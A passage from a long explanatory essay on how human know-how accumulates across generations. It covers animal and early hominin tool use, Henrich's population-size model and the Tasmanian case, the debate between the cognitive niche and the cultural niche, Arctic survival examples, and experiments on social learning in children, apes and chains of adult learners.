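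The study relies on correlations because sticks and stems rot, leaving no record of which version came first. Related groups might also share a toolset because they inherited similar dispositions. But inherited dispositions would also have to explain why the simplest behaviours do not follow the same pattern.

### How far animal traditions go

The anthropologist Thomas Morgan, who was not involved in the chimpanzee study, told Scientific American that it was the best evidence yet that wild chimpanzee traditions can evolve cumulatively (*Chimps Share Knowledge like Humans Do, Spurring Innovation*). Morgan and the biologist Marcus Feldman had already argued, in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (2024), that researchers had misidentified what sets human culture apart. In their view, several animals build on earlier innovations but stop after a few steps,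 while human culture has no obvious stopping point. They suggest that people can keep adding because they can think through long sequences of actions in which one task contains smaller ones, as cooking a meal contains making a sauce.

This proposal fits the evidence better than a strict division between humans, who accumulate improvements, and other animals, which do not. It explains how chimpanzees could combine a digging stick with a fishing stem but, as far as anyone knows, never develop a tool with dozens of parts. Gunasekaram's team prefers a social explanation for the limit, which is that chimpanzee groups have too little contact with one another to combine many improvements.

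When a chimpanzee improves a tool, the improvement can easily fail to spread. *Atypical tool and object use in wild immature chimpanzees reveals developmental pathways to innovation* (Bădescu, McKerracher and colleagues, 2025) reports 67 occasions on which young chimpanzees at Ngogo, Uganda, used objects. Adults there chew leaves into a sponge to soak up drinking water. A six-year-old female used a clump of moss instead, which needs no preparation and worked better than leaves in an experiment elsewhere. None of the others seem to have copied her. Moss sponges did spread through a group at Budongo, also in Uganda, where the inventor was the top-ranking male. Chimpanzees may pay too little attention to juveniles for their inventions to spread.

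### Early stone tools

Human ancestors and their relatives also used much the same tools for a very long time. The oldest known stone flakes are 3.3 million years old, and flakes appear more regularly from about 2.6 million years ago. Archaeologists call most early tools Oldowan, after Olduvai Gorge in Tanzania. Toolmakers hit one stone with another at the right angle to knock off a thin, sharp flake, which could cut hide and meat.

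Some of the earliest stone flakes may not have been tools. *Wild macaques challenge the origin of intentional tool production* (Proffitt, Reeves and colleagues, 2023) describes long-tailed macaques in southern Thailand that crack oil palm nuts with stones. When a macaque misses the nut, the stones hit each other and a flake sometimes breaks off, but nobody has seen a macaque use one of these flakes. The team collected 1,119 pieces of stone from 40 nut-cracking spots, including 219 whole or broken flakes.

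Yet the macaque flakes have many of the features that archaeologists look for in deliberate tools. The team found that they could replace 20 to 30 per cent of an Oldowan collection with macaque flakes before the difference became statistically detectable. However, the macaque flakes tended to be smaller and thicker, with less cutting edge for their weight. Smithsonian Magazine's *Stone Flakes Made by Monkeys Raise Questions About Early Human Tools* reports that Tomos Proffitt, one of the researchers, said he would not call all the early hominin material unintentional. Cut marks on fossil bones also show that hominins were using sharp edges. Given the macaque flakes, though, a flake found without such evidence may not prove that anyone meant to make it.

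*Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools* explains that chimpanzees, too, knock pieces off their stone hammers but ignore the pieces, perhaps because their teeth are sharp enough for anything they need to cut. Hominins may therefore have advanced by finding a use for stone pieces that already lay around them.

Early Oldowan toolmakers changed their tools very little. *Early Oldowan technology thrived during Pliocene environmental change in the Turkana Basin, Kenya* (Braun et al., 2025) describes about 1,300 stone artefacts from Namorotukunan, a site in the basin. They come from three layers, about 2.75, 2.58 and 2.44 million years old. Over those 300,000 years, the area changed from wetland to dry, fire-prone grassland, but toolmakers kept striking the same kinds of flakes and choosing the same fine-grained stone. At 20 years per generation,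 that is about 15,000 generations.

Acheulean tools appeared about 1.76 million years ago. The best known is the handaxe, a teardrop-shaped stone with flakes removed from both faces. Handaxes take more planning to make than simple flakes, and many later ones are thinner and more symmetrical than the earliest. But hominins made recognisably similar handaxes for about 1.5 million years, across Africa and much of Eurasia.

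### When know-how began to accumulate

Tennie and some of his colleagues have extended the latent-solution hypothesis to these toolmakers, as Bandini, Reeves and colleagues (2021) discuss in *Clarifying Misconceptions of the Zone of Latent Solutions Hypothesis*. If each hominin could work out how to make a flake, the tools would stay the same for the reason that chimpanzee hammers do. In *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission* (2022) ("knapping" means shaping stone by striking it), William Snyder, Jonathan Reeves and Tennie tested whether people could work this out. They gave 28 people stones and a puzzle box that could be opened only by cutting, but no instructions or examples. The 25 who turned out to know nothing about the techniques still worked out how to make sharp flakes.

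The experiment shows that a modern human does not need a teacher to make a simple stone tool. It is weaker evidence about early hominins, whose brains were less than half the size of ours. The participants had also used knives all their lives and knew that broken glass is sharp. A hominin who had never seen a blade would first have had to realise that a sharp edge was worth making.

Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault tried to find when toolmaking became too complicated for one individual to invent. In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began during the Middle Pleistocene* (2024), they broke down the manufacture of stone tools from 57 sites into distinct kinds of steps, such as preparing an edge before striking it. They compared the number of steps with a baseline of what is possible without cumulative culture, which they estimated at one to six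 steps from the tools of other primates and from experiments with inexperienced human toolmakers.

Tools older than 1.8 million years stayed within the baseline. Tools made between then and about 600,000 years ago took four to seven steps to make, so a few slightly exceeded it. Later tools took between five and 18 steps. Paige and Perreault conclude that hominins relied on cumulative culture by at least 600,000 years ago.

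That date is best treated as the latest plausible start, because hominins may have accumulated know-how earlier in wood, hide and cord, which do not survive as stone does. Counting steps also fails to measure skill. Making a handaxe requires only a few kinds of action, but each blow has to land at the right place and angle, and modern students fall short of the best ancient examples even after dozens of hours of coached practice. It seems unlikely that hominins on three continents kept reinventing something so hard to make.

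Hominins may also have learned toolmaking from one another long before they needed to. In a 2015 experiment by Morgan and colleagues, people learned to make flakes and passed the skill along a chain of learners. Those who were taught, especially in words, made better flakes than those who had only finished examples to study. Van Leeuwen's team points out that people constantly save time by learning things from others that they could have worked out alone. A young hominin who learned to make flakes in a week by watching its mother would have had an advantage over one who needed a year, even if both made the same tool in the end.

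The tools could have stayed the same for so long because hominins copied them carefully, or because they repeatedly reinvented them, since stone breaks in the same way for everyone. Either way, they made very few improvements. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission in the human lineage during the last 3.3 million years* distinguishes culture in general, which many animals have, from cumulative culture. Early hominins probably had culture long before they had much cumulative culture.

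Hominins had thus been deliberately making stone tools for about two million years before the complexity of those tools clearly exceeded what one individual could invent. In that time they butchered large animals and spread from Africa as far as China and Java. They may also have driven some large carnivores to extinction in East Africa by stealing their kills, though the evidence is indirect. But they did not cause a worldwide collapse of large animals or control the breeding of any species. Their brains roughly doubled in size over the same period, so growing brains and stone tools together were not enough for that kind of dominance.

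Cumulative culture did not bring dominance quickly either. If Paige and Perreault's date is right, hominins had been building on inherited know-how for about half a million years before the steep decline in large animals that Bergman's team found in the genomes.

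## How inherited know-how accumulates

Know-how accumulates when someone improves a technique, others copy it well enough to keep the improvement, and the next improvement builds on it. Suppose a hunter ties a stone point to a spear with sinew, but the point keeps coming loose. Someone who has learned to tie points finds that tree resin holds them more firmly. Later, a person who grew up using resin finds that powdered ochre makes it less brittle. This person learned to use stone points, sinew and resin from others, and so did not have to work out those earlier steps.

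Tomasello compares the process to a ratchet, a wheel that turns forwards but cannot slip back. The process can fail if the new version is no better than the old one, if others don't notice it, or if they copy it so badly that they lose the improvement. The young chimpanzee's moss sponge at Ngogo, for example, apparently never spread.

People also have to give up the old technique when they see a better one. *Beyond social learning* (2021) argues that cumulative culture depends on this flexibility as much as on accurate copying. In *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children* (2022), Davis, Rawlings and colleagues studied 167 American children aged three to five. Most of those who had first learned an inefficient way to open a puzzle box switched after seeing a more efficient one, whereas chimpanzees in earlier experiments generally had not.

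### How copying errors stop the process

The more complicated a technique is, the more accurately people have to copy it. Suppose a technique has ten necessary steps and a learner gets each one right 95 per cent of the time. The learner then has about a 60 per cent chance of getting the whole technique right. With 99 per cent accuracy per step, the chance rises to about 90 per cent, but if the technique has 50 steps, it falls back to about 60 per cent.

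The risk of losing a technique also adds up over generations. If one expert teaches one apprentice in each generation, and each handover has a 10 per cent chance of failing, the technique lasts ten generations on average. If the chance of failure is 1 per cent, it lasts a hundred generations on average, which gives people ten times as long to improve it.

Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, used a simulation to compare the effects of such losses with those of inventiveness. Each simulated culture starts with two simple traits, such as tools or techniques, out of a possible ten. At each of 5,000 steps, the group invents another simple trait, combines two it already has, modifies one, or loses one. Useful traits are less likely to disappear than useless ones. The rate of loss represents copying accuracy, because traits last longer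 when people copy them accurately. The simulation does not model individual learners.

Cultures accumulated traits only if losses made up no more than half of all events. They accumulated a little at exactly half, and the number and complexity of traits were much higher at 40 per cent. The loss rate explained 75 per cent of the variation in how cumulative the cultures became. The rate of combining traits, considered alone, explained 30 per cent, and the rate of inventing simple traits from scratch had no significant effect.

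The threshold of one half results partly from the simulation's design. Each event either adds a trait or removes one, so a culture in which most events are losses is bound to shrink. But loss was still the most important factor when Lewis and Laland let the rates vary independently. Their finding about invention is harder to interpret, because the simulation doesn't let anyone invent a complex trait in one step. They also point out that nobody had measured how accurately different species copy, so the simulation can't be used to identify which animals fall below the threshold.

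Accurate copying is rarer among animals than its apparent value would suggest. *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) presents a model in which accurate copying evolves when learning alone is demanding and infrequent. Those conditions may be uncommon, which could explain why many animals learn from one another but few build on what they learn.

### Henrich's model of population size

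Know-how can accumulate even when most people copy badly, if enough of them are learning. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) gives each person a score for some skill, such as making fishing nets. In each generation, N people try to copy whoever has the highest score. The most common result is a score α points below the expert's, so α measures the loss in copying. Learners' scores also vary because of luck, mistakes and experiments, and β measures the spread. The scores follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of high scores, so an occasional learner surpasses the expert.

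The change in average skill from one generation to the next follows in three steps:

1. The best of N people scores β ln N points above the average, where ln N is the natural logarithm of N. If β is 1, the best of 100 people is 4.6 points above the average, and the best of 1,000 is 6.9 points above it.
2. The most common result for people who copy the best person is α points below that person's score. The few very high scores raise the learners' average by βε, where ε is about 0.577. The average learner therefore ends up α − βε points below the expert.
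3. The new average is the old average plus β ln N, minus α, plus βε.

The change in average skill, Δz, is therefore:

Δz = −α + β(ε + ln N)

Average skill rises only if this is greater than zero, which requires:

N > e^(α/β − ε)

A skill with α/β = 7 needs about 616 people learning from one another, and one with α/β = 8 needs about 1,674. Each additional point in the ratio multiplies the required number by e, or about 2.718. The table shows the formula's results for populations of 4,000 and 1,000 learners, with β set to 1.

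| α/β | Learners needed to keep the skill | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | about 227 | +2.87 | +1.48 |
| 7 | about 616 | +1.87 | +0.48 |
| 8 | about 1,674 | +0.87 | −0.52 |
| 9 | about 4,550 | −0.13 | −1.52 |

If α/β is 7, only about one learner in 1,100 surpasses the expert. A large population is more likely to include such a person, and everyone in the next generation can copy them. In a small population, several generations in a row often produce nobody as good as the previous expert, so the skill declines even though everyone tries to learn from the best person available.

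In the model, mistakes can therefore either degrade a skill or improve it. If all learners fall short in the same way, α is large and β is small, and the skill deteriorates quickly. If they make very different mistakes, β is larger, and one of them is more likely to improve the skill by accident. With perfect copying, both α and β would be zero and the skill would never change.

### The case of Tasmania

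Henrich developed the model to explain why Aboriginal Tasmanians had so few tools when Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century. People had walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago. Between about 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, the rising sea covered the land bridge, and the islanders lost contact with everyone else.

Henrich puts the Tasmanians' whole toolkit at about 24 items. Men hunted with one-piece spears, stones and throwing clubs. Mainland Aboriginal people had nearly all of these tools and hundreds more, including barbed fishing spears, spear-throwers, and nets for catching birds, fish and wallabies. The Tasmanians therefore had fewer ways to kill and trap animals than their neighbours. There is no reason to think they were less intelligent, and Henrich assumes that all human groups have the same mental abilities.

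The best evidence that Tasmanians lost some of their technology comes from bone tools, which people there had made at least 18,000 years ago. At Rocky Cape, on the north coast, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools in layers about 7,000 years old, but only one for every 15 in layers about 4,000 years old. Bone tools disappeared from the record about 3,500 years ago. Tasmanians had probably used some of them to make warm clothing. Europeans found Tasmanians wearing wallaby skins slung over their shoulders, while people in southern Australia wore snug possum-skin cloaks.

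Fish bones also disappear from the archaeological record about 3,800 years ago, and Tasmanians refused fish when Europeans offered it. But the evidence that they had once caught fish is disputed. Henrich mentions a suggestion that the bones came from seal stomachs, though that would not explain why seal bones continue after the fish bones stop. Early observers may also have been wrong about what Tasmanians lacked. Some believed Tasmanians could not make fire, but later research has questioned this.

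Henrich applies the model to an estimated 4,000 Tasmanians at the time of European contact. He leaves out children and assumes that men and women learned different skills, which gives about 1,000 learners for each skill. Leaving out older people, who seldom take up new techniques, reduces this to 800. With either number, a skill with α/β = 7 would survive and one with α/β = 8 would decline. This matches the general pattern in Tasmania, where stone tools improved slightly while harder crafts disappeared.

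However, nobody has measured α and β for making a bone tool or a spear-thrower. The calculation shows that a population of this size could lose difficult skills while keeping easier ones, but not that bone-working was difficult enough to be lost. Some of the missing tools may also have been invented on the mainland after the separation, and Henrich himself says that Tasmanians had "lost, or never developed" them.

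Other researchers have suggested that Tasmanians gave up clothing and fishing because they had better options in a cold, maritime climate. Henrich replies with a comparison to Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, where the climate is at least as harsh. People there used bows, harpoons, nets and sewn canoes, and making one of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools. Their population was at least twice that of Tasmania, and they remained in contact with people farther north.

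Tasmanians could also have lost some skills by chance, for example if the few people who knew a technique died before teaching it. But we would then expect someone to have reinvented useful tools over the next few thousand years, and the tools to have spread again. Henrich's model can explain why this didn't happen, because in a small population a reinvented skill would deteriorate as the original did.

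### Does population size explain toolkits?

Islands make good tests of the model because it is relatively clear who could learn from whom. In 2010, the anthropologists Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing tools of ten Pacific island societies around the time of early European contact. Larger populations tended to have more kinds of tools, and more complicated ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people in their data, had 13 kinds, while Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. The relationship was far from perfect, since the Trobriand Islands, with 8,000 people, had 19 kinds, fewer than Tikopia, which had 1,500 people.

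Ten societies is a small sample, and Hawaii's population was far larger than any of the others. Better fishing gear can also feed more people, so the gear could have caused the larger populations rather than the reverse. But the islanders had related cultures and all fished in tropical or subtropical seas, so differences in climate are a less likely explanation here than in comparisons across continents.

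A laboratory experiment can rule out the possibility that tools caused the differences in population. In 2013, Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of two, four, eight or 16 people play a computer game. The players first saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net. On each of 15 turns they made one or the other and earned points for its quality, and between turns they could learn from others in their group. Larger groups were more likely to keep both techniques and to improve them, while small groups tended to lose the net.

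The experiment supports Henrich's reasoning, but the game made it easy for players to see who had done well and copy them, as his model assumes. *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture* explains that in a closed-group study like this one, membership stays fixed and players have repeated attempts. The experiment therefore does not test whether people can preserve a skill when experts die and beginners replace them.

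The anthropologist Dwight Read criticised both the model and its application to Tasmania. He argued that the Tasmanian toolkit was adequate for the conditions there, and that differences between hunter-gatherers' toolkits depend more on the environment and how often people move than on population. Henrich (2006) replied that by "skill" he had meant knowledge as well as practical ability. That broadens what the model covers but does not settle whether Tasmanians needed the missing tools.

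*Cumulative cultural evolution and demography* (Vaesen 2012) reported that evolutionary archaeologists and anthropologists had come to widely accept the idea that population change can speed up or slow technological change. In 2016, Krist Vaesen and three archaeologists argued that neither the models nor the evidence justified this idea. Studies of hunter-gatherers on continents had mostly found no link between population and the complexity of their tools. The critics also objected that people in small societies often learn crafts from their parents, not from the best craftsman in the population.

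Henrich had included learning from parents in his 2004 paper. If people copy the best person only a fraction p of the time and otherwise copy their parents, the change in skill is p times as large, but the number of people needed stays the same. But this result assumes that children lose no skill on average when they copy their parents. That assumption is generous for a skill that other learners find hard to copy, so the objection still has some force.

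The continental studies are weaker evidence against the model, because hunter-gatherers on a continent learn from their neighbours, so the size of one group may be a poor guide to how many people share its know-how. But this also makes the model harder to test, because almost no result would count against it if researchers could include neighbours in the population whenever a small group has complicated tools. Kline and Boyd's study of islands avoids much of this problem. It makes it likely that population size affects toolmaking among isolated peoples, but it does not justify treating every change in ancient tools as evidence of a change in population.

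Henrich and Michael Muthukrishna call a population whose members learn from one another a "collective brain" and treat it as the unit that innovates. In their account, innovation depends on how many people are in contact, how accurately they learn and how much their ideas vary. *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* argues that large populations have more inventors and are less likely to lose an invention by chance.

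Contact between people matters as much as their number. By Henrich's formula, 1,000 people who all learn from one another can keep a skill with α/β = 7, but ten isolated groups of 100 would lose it. This fits the suggestion by Gunasekaram's team that chimpanzee groups have too little contact to combine many improvements. Isolation is also one possible reason why hominins took so long to gain much power over other animals after they began to accumulate know-how. If they lived in small, scattered groups, they may have repeatedly lost techniques that a larger network would have kept.

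### What helps people pass on know-how

A large population is little use if its members cannot learn from one another. Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of the social and cognitive processes underlying human cumulative culture*, compared children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys on a three-stage puzzle box. Sliding a door released the first reward, pressing a button let the door slide further and released a better one, and turning a dial gave access to the best. The animals received carrot, then apple, then grapes, while the children received increasingly attractive stickers.

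The children were three or four years old and worked in small groups. After two and a half hours, 15 of the 35 had reached the third stage. Only one of 33 chimpanzees did so in 30 hours, and none of the capuchins did in 53 hours. When the researchers trained a chimpanzee to solve all three stages and returned her to her group, the others did not do much better.

The children helped one another in ways the animals did not. Dean and colleagues saw 23 clear cases of a child teaching another, always with words, such as telling them which button to push. Children also gave away stickers 215 times, while no chimpanzee or capuchin voluntarily gave away food. Of the 15 children who reached the last stage, nine had been taught, 11 mostly copied the actions they had just seen, and 11 had received a gift. All 15 had at least one of these forms of social support, compared with only one of the eight children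 who never solved the first stage.

The researchers also looked for other reasons why the animals did badly. They found no sign that food theft hindered learning, and low-ranking chimpanzees attracted no less attention at the box than high-ranking ones. This conflicts with the suggestion that chimpanzees' inventions fail to spread because others ignore low-ranking inventors, although chimpanzees may attend differently to a box full of food than to a juvenile with a clump of moss.

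Dean's team showed that children share solutions to the box much more readily than chimpanzees do. *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning* describes a later test in which children reached the final stage without social support, so a child working alone could solve the box. The team's experiment therefore does not show that children together could build up a technique that none of them could have invented.

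In National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, the primatologist Victoria Horner asked whether children would have been as generous if they had been working for candy, and said that the data did not rule out cumulative culture in chimpanzees.

*Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language* (Morgan, Uomini and colleagues, 2015) studied the making of stone flakes, a skill that people actually passed down. It compared five ways of passing the skill along chains of learners, using 184 adults. Some learners saw only finished flakes. Others watched someone make them, received basic teaching without gestures or speech, had a teacher who could gesture, or had a teacher who could speak.

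At the start of the chains, about 3 per cent of blows produced a usable flake among people who had seen only finished flakes, compared with about 4 per cent among those who had watched someone make them, 7 per cent among those taught with gestures and 10 per cent among those taught with speech. Watching helped very little, at least in the five minutes each person had to learn.

Even with spoken teaching, performance had fallen by the fifth person in the chain to about the level of learners who had received no teaching. Information about where to strike the stone lasted longer than information about the correct angle, and teachers said less and made more mistakes as the chain went on. Morgan and colleagues attribute the decline to the short learning time. Real toolmakers could practise for years, so the experiment is better evidence of how quickly each method conveys a skill than of whether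 watching is eventually enough to learn it.

Cataldo, Migliano and Vinicius (2018), in *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language*, found that people taught stone-knapping through speech alone did worse than those taught with gestures alone or with both, and concluded that speech may have evolved for reasons unrelated to toolmaking. Group coordination is one possible reason. *The origins of language in teaching* argues instead that early language helped relatives teach one another skills such as using tools and getting hard-to-reach food.

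Stone-knapping is also a task in which a teacher can point to almost everything that matters. Words matter more when the subject is out of sight. A parent can describe a poisonous mushroom without having one, and an old hunter can say where the herds went during a drought that nobody else is old enough to remember.

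## Individual reasoning and inherited know-how

Some researchers think the know-how people pass on comes mostly from reasoning about causes, and they say humans occupy a "cognitive niche" (a niche is the way a species makes its living). Others think it mostly builds up through small improvements that nobody fully understands, and they speak of a "cultural niche". Both groups accept that people reason and learn from one another, but they disagree about which of these explains human success.

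### The case for the cognitive niche

The anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore proposed the idea of the cognitive niche in 1987, and Pinker developed it. They note that almost everything an animal eats, apart from fruit, is part of another organism that would do better to keep it. Prey evolve speed, armour and burrows, and plants evolve poisons. The animals that eat them take many generations to evolve ways around each defence. A human can find a way around one in an afternoon by thinking about how it works, while the prey still evolve new defences slowly. This would explain why large animals died out in so many places soon after people arrived.

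Pinker's main example comes from the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon, who described how the Yanomamö of the Amazon hunt armadillos, which live in long burrows with several entrances. The hunters recognise an occupied burrow by a cloud of insects around the entrance. They burn pieces of old termite nest, which give off thick smoke, and fan it inside. Smoke rising from the ground shows them the other entrances, which they seal with dirt. Then they put their ears to the ground, listen for the armadillo and dig.

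On one hunt, the men dug several holes and found nothing. One of them tore down a vine, tied a knot in the end and pushed it into the burrow as far as it would go, twirling it so that the knot made a noise. The others heard where the noise came from and marked the spot. He then broke off the vine at the entrance and laid it on the ground along the line of the burrow. They dug where they had heard the knot and found the armadillo on the first attempt.

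Pinker acknowledges that the hunters had inherited some of this knowledge and improvised the rest. Using termite nests as fuel looks inherited, and measuring the tunnel with a vine looks improvised, although the man may have seen someone else do it. Either way, he had to picture a tunnel he couldn't see and understand how a vine could measure it.

Pinker argues that reasoning evolved together with language and cooperation, so he does not think that people succeed by reasoning alone. But he sees no need to give cultural evolution a primary role in explaining the human mind, beyond what we ordinarily call history.

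### The case for the cultural niche

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, accept that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least at planning, causal reasoning and understanding other minds. But they argue that nobody is smart enough to work out, in one lifetime, everything needed to survive in even a single habitat.

A person stranded in November on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, would face average winter temperatures between −25 and −35 °C. The Netsilik, an Inuit people who live there, hunted seals in winter at the breathing holes that seals keep open in the ice. A hunter opened the icy cover, smelled the hole to check that a seal still used it, and felt the shape of the chamber below with a curved piece of antler. He then covered most of the hole with snow, hung a bit of down over the rest and stood still in the dark,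 sometimes for hours. When the down moved, he struck with a harpoon whose head came off inside the seal but stayed attached to a line.

Hunting caribou required a powerful bow, but the Inuit had only driftwood, horn and antler, which are poor materials for a long one. They made short bows, thin from front to back, and curved the tips forward to store more energy. They also lashed a web of sinew to the side that stretches when the archer draws the bow, because sinew resists stretching better than wood. In other regions people glued the sinew on, but the Inuit probably had no glue that worked in the cold and damp.

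Boyd and colleagues explain how such a bow could develop without anyone understanding it. In their example, a young man notices that his uncle's bow shoots farther than his own. The uncle's bow is thicker and less tapered, and its sinew is plaited differently. The young man copies all three features, although only the plait makes a difference. If he also copies the shape of a good bow from another village, he may end up with a better bow than either of the ones he copied, without inventing anything.

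Accidents can help too. In 1824 a Greenlandic hunter named Jens Reimer wanted to shoot from his kayak, which veered off course whenever he put down the paddle to aim. He fastened a half-submerged wooden plate to the stern, imitating a ship's rudder, but it was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters copied him, made even worse rudders and hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment. The hidden rudders kept the kayak steady, and over the next 50 years hunters refined them into a proper keel. The case partly supports both sides, because Reimer was deliberately trying to solve a problem but the solution came from other hunters' flawed copies of his rudder.

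Henrich makes the case at greater length in his book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). According to *Book Review*, a blog post about the book, he argues that the turning point was the beginning of cumulative culture, and that humans did not learn to make fire and stone tools by crossing some threshold of IQ.

Henrich gives the example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. People in the Amazon make it safe by soaking and cooking it in several stages. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* points out that even amounts of cyanide too small to taste do serious harm over the long term. Someone who skipped a step to save work would notice no immediate difference and might not fall ill for years. Reasoning from experience would therefore tend to make people drop steps that protect them.

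Food taboos in Fiji are similar. They forbid pregnant and breastfeeding women to eat several kinds of fish and other sea animals that can contain dangerous toxins. The women share these taboos but explain them quite differently, which suggests that they learn the rules without the reasons.

Boyd and colleagues also object to the idea that learning from others helps mainly by saving effort. Suppose the best way to hunt yields ten units of food and working it out takes effort equal to two units, so everyone who works it out gains eight. The first person to copy a neighbour gains the full ten, so copying spreads. As it spreads, more people copy someone who was also copying, and because conditions change, the method they learn is more often out of date. Copying stops spreading when copiers also gain only eight on average, which leaves the population no better off than when nobody copied.

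Copying makes people better off on average only if it gives them better information as well as saving them effort. It can do this if people work things out for themselves when that is easy and copy when it is hard, or if improvements accumulate. This is a good argument against the view that easier learning is enough, but a weaker one against Pinker, who also says that people build on one another's discoveries.

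### Explorers who starved

Sir John Franklin left Britain in 1845 with two ships to look for a sea route along the north coast of North America. It was the best-equipped polar expedition Britain had ever sent, with food for three years. The ice trapped the ships near King William Island in 1846, and the men eventually abandoned them and tried to walk out. All 129 died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. Boyd points out in *Culture* that Inuit had raised their children in the same region for at least 700 years.

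The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He sought out the Netsilik and learned from them how to make fur clothing, hunt seals and drive dog sleds. He and his crew survived and became the first to sail the whole route.

Franklin's men had the same kind of brains as the Netsilik and about two years to learn how to survive in the Arctic. Their deaths are good evidence that human intelligence does not let people quickly work out how to live there. But the expedition, which Boyd's team presents as a natural experiment, is a poor one. Many of the men were ill, perhaps partly from lead in their tinned food. The crew also numbered more than a hundred, in a habitat that Boyd and colleagues describe as unproductive even by Arctic standards, so the island might not have fed them even if they had all been expert seal hunters. The Netsilik lived there in small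 groups, and Amundsen's expedition had only seven men.

Stories like this are also a biased sample, because explorers who manage to feed themselves attract less attention. Pinker could also say that the ancestors of the Inuit reasoned their way to harpoons and snow houses over many generations, and that two years was too short for Franklin's men to do the same.

The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are better evidence, because they already knew how to live in the Arctic. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older, more knowledgeable members, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their belongings. Explorers who wintered there in 1853 and 1861 found that the Polar Inuit had no kayaks, bows or fishing spears. They could not hunt caribou or catch many of the fish in the local streams, and their numbers were falling.

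The Polar Inuit remembered tools such as the kayak but could not work out how to make them. When Inuit from Baffin Island arrived in about 1862 and showed them how, they adopted the tools at once, and their population grew. Lack of need or materials therefore cannot explain why they had gone without for 40 years. Healthy, experienced people who needed kayaks had failed to reinvent them, although their small community also had few potential inventors.

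### Apes and small children

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans on 16 tasks. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as following a reward as it moved between cups, choosing the larger of two amounts, or picking a tool that would work. The remaining six were about other minds, such as learning a solution by watching someone, understanding a pointing finger, or recognizing what someone was trying and failing to do.

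If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have led by about the same amount on both kinds of task. Herrmann's team expected them to lead only on the social tasks, because it thought humans had evolved special skills for learning from others, which children then use to learn everything else. The table gives the average percentage of correct responses.

| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
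|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding others' minds | 65 | 40 | 36 |

The averages fit the prediction very well, but the tie on causality depends on one task, in which each participant had a single chance to rake in a reward with a stick. In that task, 74 per cent of chimpanzees succeeded, compared with 23 per cent of children. The children did better on each of the other three causality tasks, such as working out from a rattle which cup held the reward, and averaged about 80 per cent across the three, compared with 63 per cent for the chimpanzees. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that humans may be better at understanding hidden causes in general, and that other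 people's thoughts may be just one kind of hidden cause.

Guessing also made the physical scores more alike. Participants could succeed by chance in 90 per cent of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones. Much of the social gap comes from the social-learning task, which had only three trials. Without it, the children's lead falls from 38 percentage points to about 20.

Another problem is the difference in age. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children had been walking and talking for about a year. If a toddler can match a chimpanzee that is nearly grown up, the toddler's brain may have much further to develop. Herrmann's team attributes children's later progress mainly to what they learn from their culture, but testing them at only one age cannot separate the effects of culture from those of brain development.

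Later studies raised doubts about how well the tests measure intelligence. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons, whose results were largely comparable to those of the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports much the same for ravens. Either monkeys and ravens are about as clever as apes, or the tests fail to detect some of the differences, in which case they could also fail to detect differences between apes and children.

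The social gap may also be smaller than it looked in 2007. According to *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, chimpanzees that watch a person look for a hidden object seem to expect the person to search where he wrongly thinks it is. But no later result removes the children's enormous lead in learning by watching. The 2007 study is good evidence that humans are specialised for social learning from an early age, but weak evidence that they are otherwise no cleverer than chimpanzees.

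### The wheel experiment

In 2019 Maxime Derex, Robert Boyd and two colleagues tested whether a device can improve without its makers understanding it better. They built a wheel with four spokes and a movable weight on each, which rolled down a one-metre track. The wheel spins up more easily when the weights are close to the hub. It also starts faster if the weights are placed unevenly so that its centre of mass begins high up.

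French students took part in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts to make the wheel roll as fast as possible, and saw the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. Afterwards, each student predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs.

The average speed on a student's last attempt rose from about 124 metres an hour for the first students in the chains to 146 for the fifth, close to the maximum of about 154. But test scores did not rise. The first students got an average of 4.6 out of ten answers right and the fifth got 4.5, a little better than guessing.

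In another 14 chains, the students could also pass on a written theory of how the wheel worked, but these chains improved no faster. Most of the theories were incomplete or wrong, and a student who inherited a theory about only one of the two principles tended to understand that principle better and the other one worse. The theories seem to have narrowed what the students tried. For example, those who read that the weights should be close to the hub mostly built balanced wheels, so they rarely saw how an unbalanced one performed.

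However, in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, the cognitive scientist Olivier Morin points out that the students avoided arrangements that would have made the wheel worse in both respects. Their understanding, though imperfect, may have saved them many useless attempts.

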